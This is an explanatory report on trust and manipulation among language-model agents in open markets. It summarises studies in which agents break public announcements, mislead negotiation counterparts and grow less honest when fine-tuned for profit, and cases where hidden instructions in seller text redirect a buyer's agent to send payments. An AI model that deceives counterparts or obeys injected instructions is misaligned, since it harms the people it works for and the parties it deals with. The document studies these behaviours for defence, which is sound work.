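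A fourth word wouldn't work because even if the first range had no width, the other three would need 20, 40 and 60 hours, which add up to more than 100. In general, a sender with bias *b*, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, can convey *N* distinguishable messages only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Tejo's bias is 0.05 on this scale, so it can convey at most three. If Tejo's bias were 0.25, the second range would have to be 100 hours wider than the first, which would leave no room for the first, so the buyer would learn nothing from Tejo's words.

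These figures are upper limits. There is also an equilibrium in which Tejo talks at random and the buyer ignores it. Agents can exceed these limits if lying has consequences, for example because they will deal again or Tejo has a deposit at stake, or if Tejo can prove its claim cryptographically.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether language models talk this way. In more than 39,000 calls, they gave eight models the sender's role and told each one the true state, its bias and the payoff rule. In theory, a listener can recover between 18% and 53% of the information about the state when biases range from 0.01 to 0.12. The models' messages contained 82% to 96% of it, excluding one model that often ignored the required format. Most models stated the true value plus their bias, such as 0.54 when the state was 0.50 and the bias 0.04. Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their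 own payoff made almost no difference.

This offers buyers limited reassurance, because the listener in this analysis was a statistical program that had learned to subtract the exaggeration after being fitted to many messages from the same model with the same bias. A buyer that met the agent for the first time and took its figure literally would pay too much. The agent's candour may also depend on the prompt. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many categories the theory allows, the reasoning models named the correct category in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others almost never did. An owner may therefore be able to make its agent strategically vague just by asking it to be.

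### Free text in a fixed envelope

A2A leaves the content and meaning of messages almost entirely to the agents. It standardises the structure of messages and tasks, including their identifiers, separate parts for text, files and structured data, and a list of task states such as "working" and "completed".

This makes A2A far more flexible than FIPA ACL. The buyer's agent can ask Tejo to keep the product names in Portuguese and explain clause 14 in a footnote, even though no standard message exists for those requests. But software can't reliably determine whether "we're aiming for Friday" creates a commitment, and two language models may interpret it differently. The state "completed" means only that Tejo's side considers the job finished. Free text also lets the sender try to persuade the recipient or hide instructions in a message.

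Samuele Marro and colleagues proposed a compromise called Agora in 2024. Agents start in natural language. When they keep having the same kind of exchange, one of them proposes a protocol document, which describes a stricter format in plain text. A cryptographic fingerprint identifies the exact version. Each agent's language model then writes a short program to handle these messages, so the agents no longer need a model for routine traffic. They can return to natural language whenever something doesn't fit the format.

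After ten jobs, for example, Tejo and the furniture maker might agree that every quote must contain a page count, a price, a deadline with a time zone and an expiry time. The buyer's program could then reject any quote without a deadline. In a demonstration with 100 agents, using Agora cost about a fifth as much as using natural language alone.

No central body has to approve an Agora format, which suits an open network. But each agent uses its own model to interpret the document, and one might read "deadline" as when Tejo sends the file while the other reads it as when the file arrives. The agents could reduce this risk by writing into the document which commitments each message creates, as Chopra and Singh recommend. Even then, a valid date in the deadline field doesn't show that Tejo will meet it.

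Zhang and colleagues propose giving each agent a software layer that turns a task described in ordinary language into procedures for verification, negotiation and execution. Language models would also draft the rules of cooperation, look for ways to exploit them and revise them. Zhang and colleagues include a plan for evaluating this rule-writing, but no test results yet.

### Do language-model agents keep their promises?

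Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-round games. The prompt told the model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the opportunities to gain at its expense. In most cases, they didn't acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

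However, the experimenters wrote the announcements themselves and told each model to maximise its own outcome. A model that acts against an announcement it didn't write isn't clearly breaking its promise. The experimenters also asked for only brief reasoning, so if a model didn't mention the promise, that is weak evidence that it overlooked it.

A second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models make their own promises. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action. After seeing the results, each agent rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5, and it was shown these ratings again before the next round.

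How often a model acted against its announcements depended heavily on the game. When all five agents ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 61.9% of its announcements, depending on the game, and Llama 4 Maverick between 10.2% and 98.6%. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% in one game and 96.7% in another. In the games with the most broken announcements, the model had already described the deviation in its private plan in more than 90% of cases. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and that their rates don't estimate how often deployed agents deceive.

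A broken announcement isn't always harmful. In the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs 2 points and is worth 5 to the diner, and an expensive one costs 8 and is worth 10. Everyone gets 3 points if all order cheaply and 2 if all order expensively, but a diner gains 3.8 points by switching to the expensive dish while the others keep their orders. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements and earned 2 points each. Llama agents broke 98.4%, but they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so they earned 2.99.

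Mixing models caused more trouble. A single Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 points per round, while the others averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they averaged 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treated announcements as non-binding. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. The gap was wider when the Llama agent announced last, because by then it had heard more misleading announcements.

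When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they still ordered the expensive dish but announced it truthfully. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but their payoffs stayed at 2 points. Greater honesty and trust had not led them to cooperate, so a buyer would need to check both whether an agent's statements are true and whether the agent is worth dealing with.

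### Misleading claims in negotiations

Sellers rarely reveal the lowest price they would accept, which is a normal part of bargaining. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, examined whether agents go further and mislead. They ran 320 negotiations with each of five models over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and the seller both sent a price and a message. They traded at the midpoint as soon as the buyer's bid reached the seller's asking price. In half of the negotiations, only one side knew the other's price limit.

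GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of the better-informed side from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. The averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. In one example, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The exact scores should be treated with some caution because GPT-5.2 was also one of the five models under test.

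The misleading claims didn't help the agents that made them. The buyer got 58% to 70% of the available gain when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller got 62% to 68% when only the buyer knew them. Theory predicts that the informed side gets more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side conceded towards it.

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues fine-tuned agents to make more money, the agents struck better deals but became less honest. Training buyer and seller together favoured the seller and reduced their combined gains. An owner who rewards profit could therefore get a deceptive negotiator without asking for lies.

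Other experiments also found agents misleading their counterparts, often without much success:

- In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some models invented claims about their fallback options, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so most.
- In bidding experiments described in *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents' deception rates exceeded 84% even when the prompt said nothing about deception. Explicit permission led them to include more falsehoods but didn't win them more bids.
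- *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies supply-chain deals in which only the buyer knows how high demand is. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns on average, while low-demand buyers posed as high-demand ones in only 1.3%. But the high-demand buyers did this least in the conditions where theory predicts it most.

### Acting on distrust

An agent that detects a dishonest partner still has to act on that information. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate projects with five issues each, such as budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent had a secret goal of making every negotiation fail, but had to give reasons that suited its public role. The same five agents negotiated 20 times and updated their trust in one another after each negotiation.

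Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating trust. In the first, the language model only counted good and bad behaviour, and Jøsang and Ismail's beta formula turned the counts into a score. In the second, the model scored each agent on five set measures, and in the third, on criteria it chose itself. By the fifth negotiation in the main experiment, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments. The beta formula was the most consistent, at 89.5% to 95.4% overall.

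These accurate scores did not raise the deal rate by themselves. In a second setting, with fewer hard bargainers, Grok 4.1 Fast agents reached a deal 45.5% of the time without trust scores and 35.5% to 45% of the time with them. When the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes, the rate rose to between 58% and 68.5%. Random scores with the same explanation gave a rate of 55.5%, but the increase over having no scores could have been due to chance.

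Sarker and colleagues tested whether the improvement came from better scores or from better use of them. They gave agents that had the explanation the scores that Grok agents had formed without it. Deals became 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points more common, so most of the improvement came from how the agents used the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents gained less, and the explanation made no clear difference to them.

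Every negotiation had at least one deal that all four honest agents could accept and could have passed without the saboteur. Some honest agents still voted against such deals because they expected the saboteur to vote no and assumed the deal would fail anyway.

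## How do agents influence one another, and when is it manipulation?

An agent can influence others without convincing them of anything, as the saboteur did in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations. Such influence is manipulation if it deceives an agent or bypasses its judgement, but it isn't always obvious whether it does.

One test for manipulation is to imagine that the recipient learned everything about how a message came about, including who sent it, what the sender knew and what the sender wanted. The message is manipulative if it works only while the recipient doesn't know these things. The table applies this test to four messages that Tejo, the translation agent, might send the furniture maker's agent.

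| What Tejo sends | Why it works | If the buyer's agent knew everything | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your wording refers to dispatch, but clause 2 defines delivery as arrival" | It gives a reason that the buyer can check in clause 2 | It would work just as well | Argument |
| "Eleven of my twelve furniture clients use this wording", which is true | Many others have accepted the wording | It depends on whether those clients could judge it | Social pressure |
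| "The translators' association has certified me", which is false | The buyer believes something untrue | It would fail | Deception |
| A translation containing invisible text that orders the reader's software to release the payment | The buyer's agent mistakes the text for an order from its principal | It would fail | Hidden instruction |

The claim about the eleven clients is the hardest to classify. If they read Japanese and checked the wording separately, their agreement is good evidence. If they can't read it, they accepted what Tejo delivered, and Tejo is using a true statement to suggest a check that never took place. Whether that is manipulation is disputable, because negotiators routinely choose which true facts to mention.

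Singh's objection also applies to false statements, because the buyer can't establish what Tejo "knew", but the buyer can look for a pattern. Suppose Tejo's bills have contained 20 errors, and 19 of them were in Tejo's favour. If errors were equally likely to go either way, 19 or more would favour Tejo only about once in 50,000 cases. The pattern may come from training that rewarded profit rather than from anyone's plan, but the buyer needs the same protection either way.

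Timing can also influence a buyer. Tejo might send its offer within a second because it has learned that buyers' agents tend to take the first offer they receive. The offer is honest, but its speed exploits this weakness. By the test above, this is manipulation if a buyer that knew about the weakness would have waited for other offers.

### When agents average their opinions

Influence also spreads through groups. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a model in which each agent starts with a numerical opinion, such as its estimate of how many hours of legal checking a contract needs. In every round, it replaces that opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including its own. If *xⱼ* is agent *j*'s current opinion and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight that agent *i* gives it, agent *i*'s new opinion is the sum of *wᵢⱼxⱼ* over all agents *j*. Each agent's weights add up to 1.

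If all the agents listen to one another, at least indirectly, their opinions settle on a single number. An agent has more effect on that number if many others listen to it, and more still if many agents listen to those others. The calculation of each agent's effect is the same as EigenTrust's without the pre-trusted peers.

Averaging cancels out honest errors, but it also gives a liar some influence. Suppose three honest agents estimate 10 hours, and an attacker that sells legal checking says 40. The table shows the result when every identity counts equally.

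| Attacking identities | Mean of all estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 22 | 10 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 |
| 6 | 30 | 40 |

The median is the middle value when the estimates are in order, or halfway between the middle two. A single attacker can't move it, however extreme its claim. If the attacker said 4,000 hours, the mean would jump to 1,007.5, but the median would stay at 10. But an attacker with more identities than there are honest agents can set the median to any value. So the median is safe only if something, such as deposits or the friendship graphs described earlier, limits the number of identities.

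Repeated averaging makes even one attacker more powerful. If the attacker keeps saying 40, the honest agents close a quarter of their remaining gap to 40 in each round. Their estimates rise from 10 to 17.5, 23.1 and 27.3 in the first three rounds, and reach 38.3 after ten. Giving the attacker a weight of only 1% slows this down, but the estimates still reach 29 after 100 rounds.

The honest agents can stop the drift by holding on to their own evidence. In a variant that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, each agent always gives some weight to its original opinion. If the honest agents give half the weight to their original estimate of 10 and half to the current average, their estimates settle at 16.

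### Agreement when some participants lie

An attacker can also tell different agents different things. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a story about generals who must agree whether to attack or retreat, even though some of them are traitors.

Suppose a coordinator tells two translators which of two glossaries to use. One translator, Tejo, hears "the first", but the other says it heard "the second". Tejo can't tell whether the coordinator gave conflicting instructions or the other translator is lying. With a third translator, they can exchange what they heard and follow the majority. If the coordinator gave conflicting instructions, the three honest translators compare the same three reports and reach the same answer. If one translator lied, each honest one still has two true reports out of three.

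In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport showed that, in general, honest participants exchanging unsigned messages can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of all participants are faulty. Signatures relax this limit, because two contradictory signed instructions would expose the coordinator. However, these methods secure agreement without checking whether claims are true, so a participant that tells everyone the same lie can go undetected.

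The rule also depends on a fixed list of participants. Seven honest agents can tolerate three dishonest ones but not four, and an attacker that can register freely can add a fourth within seconds. Bitcoin weights participants by computing power instead of counting identities, and other blockchains weight them by deposits. Both methods make influence expensive, but a wealthy participant can still buy it and act dishonestly.

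### Conventions that a minority can overturn

Researchers have to measure how language-model agents influence one another, because the agents don't follow a fixed averaging formula. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a naming game in which software pairs agents at random and each agent picks a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if they pick the same letter and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its own last few encounters, but nothing in the prompt indicates that the agent belongs to a larger group.

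Populations of 24 agents, choosing from ten letters, each settled on one letter without central coordination. This took about 15 rounds for three of the four models. The agents' shared history could create a preference that no agent had at the start. When the choice was between Q and M, individual Llama 3 agents showed no significant preference, but all 40 Llama 3 populations settled on M.

Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had agreed on one letter and added committed agents that always picked the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest.

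| Model | Population | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. The models had no common threshold, and the Llama 3.1 population abandoned Q without any outside pressure.

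In 2025 Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg questioned whether such results reflect real interaction, arguing that the models might be reproducing experiments described in their training data. But Ashery and colleagues had also used random strings as names, and the populations still developed shared preferences.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) repeated the game with twelve open-weight models that anyone can download and run on a single consumer graphics card. The test gave a threshold for seven of them. Two needed a committed minority of 20%, and five needed at least 30%. For two other models, even 40% wasn't enough. These figures are coarse because the experiment tested only a few minority sizes, and they don't show how the largest models behave.

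Agents that run on the same model can agree because they have the same habits, before any of them has influenced another. A further check showed that this explained some of the apparent influence. In five models, every pair agreed from the first encounters, always on the first name in the list. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the names in a different order, the populations still agreed on one name, but took 75 to 129 encounters.

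An attacker may also need a smaller minority if it proceeds in stages. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) fitted a mathematical model of large populations to the behaviour of agents running on four open-weight models, then used it to calculate the threshold for every pair of eight conventions. In one DeepSeek population, a minority of 3% could replace one convention with another, but the reverse change took more than 63%.

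Suppose committed agents must make up 45% of a population to replace convention A with B directly, but only 10% to move it from A to C and 15% to move it from C to B. One committed group that promotes C first and then B needs only 15%. Two separate groups acting in turn would need 25% between them, which is still less than 45%. Flint and colleagues found such shortcuts, some of which led to conventions that no minority could have established directly. The shortcuts were rare, however, and with one intermediate step, fewer than 10% of routes required a smaller combined share of the population than the direct change.

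The agents in these experiments were right to follow the others, since they scored only by matching them. Their task resembles agents in a market agreeing on whether "deadline" means the time a seller sends a file or the time it arrives. A determined minority of sellers could shift that convention without lying. But whether a delivery clause is accurate doesn't depend on how many agents say so, so testing how agents influence each other's beliefs about such facts requires a different kind of experiment.

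### Giving up a correct answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often abandon a correct judgement when everyone else in the room contradicts them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open-weight models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered it again after reading what several other models had supposedly answered. The table shows how often a model gave up a correct answer for its peers' wrong one.

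| What the model reads | General knowledge (MMLU) | Difficult science (GPQA) | Short facts (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gives a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most give the wrong answer, one gives the right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All give the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All give it and sound certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All give it with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

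Some of the abandoned answers had been lucky guesses. To reduce this effect, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a model had kept when one peer contradicted it. When peers unanimously disagreed, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on general knowledge and 34.4% on difficult science.

The rates depended mainly on whether the model could check the answer itself. On the short facts, models gave way most often when the answer was a number (77.5%) or a date (74.4%), which is a concern for agents that negotiate prices and deadlines. Peers were less persuasive when they sounded certain than when they made a plain statement. It is reasonable for models to discount certainty, since Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among the common faults of language models.

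One supporter is often enough to help a person hold out against a group, but may not be enough for smaller models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model hears from seven peers, and any that give the right answer count as allies. Models with at least 27 billion parameters (a measure of size) followed the wrong peers 7.1% of the time with no ally, 4.3% with two and 0.3% with four. The two smallest models did so 27.8% of the time with no ally and 29.2% with one. Their rate fell to 15.2% with three allies and 3.5% with four, a majority of the seven.

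The smaller models thus behaved much as if they were counting votes, which an attacker can easily exploit by creating Sybils. Hussain and Nielbo found no link between size and conformity, perhaps because all their models had at least 14 billion parameters in total. Among these models, those that answered more questions correctly on their own conformed less often.

Some systems let agents debate, reading one another's answers and revising their own over several rounds, which can help. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, cited by Hussain and Nielbo, non-expert judges became more accurate after hearing expert debaters, and more accurate still when the debaters had learned to be persuasive. But the judges heard both sides, so each debater had an opponent to expose its errors. The furniture maker's agent might hear only from Tejo, or from Tejo and five Sybils that pretend to disagree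 at first and then agree. The peer agents in Hussain and Nielbo's study followed a script and spoke only once, so the rates in a live debate could be higher or lower.

### False credentials and first offers

A buyer in a market also has to choose among competing sellers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Microsoft simulated markets for restaurant meals and building work. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as outdoor seating, and a purchase missing even one of them was worth nothing to the customer. The customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

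Some businesses used manipulative descriptions, in which they claimed awards they had never won, invented satisfied customers, spread fear about competitors or included instructions aimed at the customer's agent.

| Customer's model | Response to false credentials, invented popularity and fear | Response to injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
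| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect when the instructions used emergency language |
| GPT-4o | Paid manipulative businesses more | Often sent them all its payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Particularly vulnerable to false credentials and invented popularity | Often sent them all their payments |

Stronger models were harder to fool, and newer models have since replaced those in the table. But the tactics were crude and didn't adapt to the customers' defences. The results don't show how well the same models would resist a false credential from a plausible-looking association, or a seller that kept rewriting its description until it worked.

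Even without false claims, every model had a serious bias toward the first offer. Customers' agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever took the third. GPT-4.1 came closest to comparing offers, but in the building market it still chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 best resisted manipulative descriptions but took the first offer every time under some conditions, so an agent that is good at rejecting false claims can evidently still be bad at comparing honest offers.

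Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding quickly gave businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If buyers favor fast responses this strongly, Tejo has more reason to invest in answering quickly than in translating well.

Raising the number of search results from three to 100 also reduced the total benefit to customers, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may understate its ability. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. This suggests that someone with many identities could do harm just by filling the search results with unsuitable offers, although the experiment didn't test this.

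### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to instruct an agent to stand by its own judgement, but this also makes it ignore more good advice. Hussain and Nielbo measured this effect by adding a test in which the model started with a wrong answer and all its peers gave the right one. Without any defence, the models accepted the correction 59.6% of the time on general knowledge questions. A prompt called Reflection helped them keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers, but made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections. The prompt therefore improves accuracy only if cases where the agent is right and its peers are all wrong are at least about twice as common as cases where the agent is wrong and its peers are all right.

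All five prompts that demanded an immediate answer had much the same trade-off, including one that Hussain and Nielbo had designed to avoid it. Adding a devil's advocate that proposed a second wrong answer helped very little. A dissenter helped when it was right, which a system's designer can't arrange in advance.

Working through the problem first did better, but only where the model could find the answer by reasoning. In mathematics and the physical sciences, it raised the share of correct answers kept by 7.2 points and the share of corrections accepted by 9.6 points. It made no clear difference on recall questions, and on the difficult science questions the models accepted fewer corrections. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that looking up a source or using a tool might help there, but they haven't tested this. The furniture maker's agent could work out how many pages a contract has before asking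 anyone else, but it couldn't work out a Japanese delivery clause this way.

Hidden instructions need a different defence: treating every message as data and never as an order. The furniture maker could use one model, with no access to money or correspondence, to read Tejo's message and copy the price, page count and deadline into a form. The program that makes the decision would see only the form. A hidden order to release the payment would then reach only the first model, which couldn't carry it out. Labelling the message as data is a weaker defence, because the model that makes the decision would still read the text and might obey it.

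The form also blocks influence that the buyer should want, such as Tejo's warning that clause 14 is ambiguous, which doesn't fit in any of the fields. Adding a comments field would let Tejo send the warning, but it would also let Tejo write anything else. The form doesn't help against deception either.

An agent can guard against repeated claims by tracking where each one came from. If forty agents report that a legal term is outdated, but all of them got this from the same glossary service, their reports amount to one piece of evidence. Signed messages could include their sources, but a sender can leave out a source or invent one, and language models often lose track of sources when they summarise. Some witnesses will also refuse to reveal who told them something, especially if they fear retaliation.

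Even separate sources may share the same errors. Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, together they are worth as much as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. With forty estimates and a correlation of 0.1, the result is about 8. With a correlation of 0.5, it is just under 2, and a thousand more estimates would barely change it. Bin Tareaf's populations agreed before they had interacted, which suggests that forty agents running on the same model may well be closer to the second case.

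To use the formula, the buyer needs an estimate of *r*. It could compare the agents' past mistakes, but a patient attacker can have its Sybils make different mistakes. It could also discount agents that run on the same model, but A2A doesn't reveal which model an agent uses, and the discount would also penalize honest agents that chose a popular model.

To avoid favoring the first offer, the buyer's agent can wait until a fixed time, put the offers into a random order and then compare them all. Random order matters because one small model, Qwen3-4B, chose whichever of three identical businesses came third in the search results more than half the time. Waiting delays the furniture maker by a few hours, and the furniture maker may lose a good translator that has other clients. It also gives an attacker more time to submit offers under new names, so the agent would need to limit how many offers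 it considers.

Finally, an agent can limit how much any one sender influences it by capping each sender's weight or using the median. The limit applies equally to a liar and to the only participant that knows the answer. Suppose three agents that can't read Japanese estimate that the contract needs 10 hours of legal checking, and a qualified reviewer correctly says 40. The numbers are the same as in the attack described earlier, so the median is again 10. To give the reviewer more weight, the buyer's agent needs a reason to trust it that doesn't come from the other three, such as a credential or a record of legal work that someone competent has checked.

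## What has happened in open agent networks so far?

The furniture maker's agent might look for such a record in the registries of ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for agents' identities and track records. The registries went live on 29 January 2026. Anyone can add an agent, or review one without proving that they hired it, so the first months show what happens to reputation without those controls.

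### What ERC-8004 records

Authors from MetaMask, Google, Coinbase and the Ethereum Foundation proposed the standard on Ethereum in August 2025. It defines three registries, each a program that runs on a blockchain.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that the owner can sell. The token can point to a registration file, stored elsewhere, that lists the agent's name, abilities and addresses. The owner can set a wallet to receive the agent's payments by signing with that wallet's key. When the token is transferred, the program erases the wallet's address so that clients don't keep paying the previous owner, but the reviews stay with the agent's number.

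The reputation registry stores ratings. A client of Tejo, the translation agent, could enter the number 95, add a tag such as "quality" to show what the number measures, and link to a file with details of the job. The registry rejects ratings from the agent's owner and from anyone the owner has authorised to operate the agent. A client can withdraw a rating, which stays visible but no longer counts. Anyone can post a reply to a rating.

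The validation registry is meant to hold the results of independent checks, such as another agent repeating a job. Nobody had used it on the three busiest blockchains by 13 May 2026, so the furniture maker's agent could not have used it there to find a legal translation that someone competent had checked.

The Ethereum standard leaves most of the work of judging agents to others. It sets no scale for ratings, defines no official score and doesn't require a reviewer to have hired the agent. It also doesn't cover payments, although a review can link to a proof of payment. The blockchain stops anyone from secretly altering a review, but it also preserves false reviews.

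Ethereum's original draft of August 2025 required each review to cite an authorisation, which the agent gave the client when accepting a task. This would have blocked attacks from reviewers who had never dealt with the agent. It would not have stopped Mondego, the dishonest translator, from authorising its own Sybils. An agent might also have tried to withhold authorisation from clients that seemed likely to complain. The live version does not require authorisation, so it is open to both false praise and false complaints.

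### Mostly empty registrations

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review recorded up to 13 May 2026 on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, the three blockchains with the most ERC-8004 activity.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
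| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with at least one review | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents (7%) had a valid file that listed at least one service. This count is based on the services declared in the files, which may not respond, although the paper's abstract calls them live. The number of agents a buyer could hire may therefore be even lower.

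Many registrations came in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of all agents. Ownership looks much more even on BNB Smart Chain, where the top 1% owned 12.1%. But 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that blockchain, share a single description, of a "multi-chain trading agent". Tens of thousands of owners may have used the same template, or a few parties may have spread their agents over many wallets.

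Bulk registration can have an ordinary explanation, since a platform can create thousands of identities without running all the agents itself. One account on Base registered 6,975 agents and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Xiong and colleagues linked that account to a platform called Nookplot. Another project, Olas, keeps 605 identities in a shared contract, each tied to a separate service.

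Xiong and colleagues counted an agent as maintained if it had a reasonably complete registration and its owner had been active after the initial set-up, such as by updating a file or replying to a review. Only 0.9% of agents met both conditions. This measure probably misses some working agents, since an owner may have no reason to edit a file that is still correct.

### Ratings that don't measure the same thing

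A rating can be any number up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, and reviewers use it for very different things.

| Tag | Ratings | Values | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| personality | 5,309 | 65 to 95 | A score out of 100 |
| health-check | 13 | 3 to 4 | A score out of 5 |
| miner-vouch | 957 | All 1 | Yes |
| trade | 2,946 | All 0 | No |
| revenues | 732 | 50 to 4,971 | An amount of money |

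Suppose one client gives Tejo 5 out of 5 and another gives it 100 out of 100. The average is 52.5, although both clients were fully satisfied. The furniture maker's agent could ask only for ratings with one particular tag, but those may also mix scales. Under the tag "review" on Ethereum, some reviewers rated out of 5 and others out of 100.

Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with reviews on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. The agents' scores on the two blockchains were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If the scores measured an agent's general quality, agents that did well on one blockchain should tend to do well on the other. The correlation may be low partly because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare.

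### How to move an average

The averages would be easy to manipulate even if everybody used the same scale. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, and an attacker wants the average to be *τ*. One extra rating is enough if its value is:

(*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm*

If an agent has four ratings that average 80, a single rating of 130 (5 × 90 − 4 × 80) raises the average to 90. A single rating could also lower an average. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

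A limit of 100 per rating would prevent this, but the attacker could post several ratings of 100. With *k* of them, the new average is (*nm* + 100*k*) / (*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to *τ* and solving for *k* gives:

*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*)

An agent with four ratings that average 80 therefore needs 4 × 10 / 10 = 4 false ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, since (320 + 400) / 8 = 90. An agent with 400 honest ratings at the same average would need 400 false ones, so a long record gives some protection when ratings have an upper limit.

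That protection is weak if ratings cost almost nothing. The median fee for posting one was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. At those fees, four false ratings would cost about 22 cents on Ethereum and one cent on Base. The median agent on each blockchain needed only one rating of 100 to reach an average of 90.

Xiong and colleagues compared these costs with the money agents had earned. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the researchers could trace to them, the median had received 70 cents, 259 times the cost of one rating. This suggests that most of these reputations protected little trade, although the comparison leaves out some payments, including those that went through escrow. It also doesn't show that an attack would be profitable, because an attacker gains only if buyers consult the scores and change their choice.

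### Reviews without evidence of a job

A reviewer can support a rating with a file that cites a payment or a task, but few do. Among reviews with a readable file, 95.4% on Ethereum, 98.7% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain cited neither. Among all reviews, the figures are 98.7%, 99.3% and 100%.

A client may have hired an agent but left out the evidence, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer's wallet on Base had ever sent the kind of USDC transfer that x402 payments use. Only 6.2% had, and these wallets wrote 5.1% of the reviews. The other reviewers can't have paid for an agent's work through x402 from the wallet they reviewed it with. But they could have paid from another wallet or by another method, or reviewed a free service, so the result doesn't prove that 94.9% of reviews were false.

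### Tracing reviewers through their money

A new wallet usually needs a little cryptocurrency for fees before it can post a review. To look for Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced the wallet that first funded each reviewer, then the wallet that first funded that one, and so on back to a starting point. They flagged reviewers who shared a starting point, even on different blockchains, and recalculated every agent's score without the flagged reviewers' reviews.

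| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
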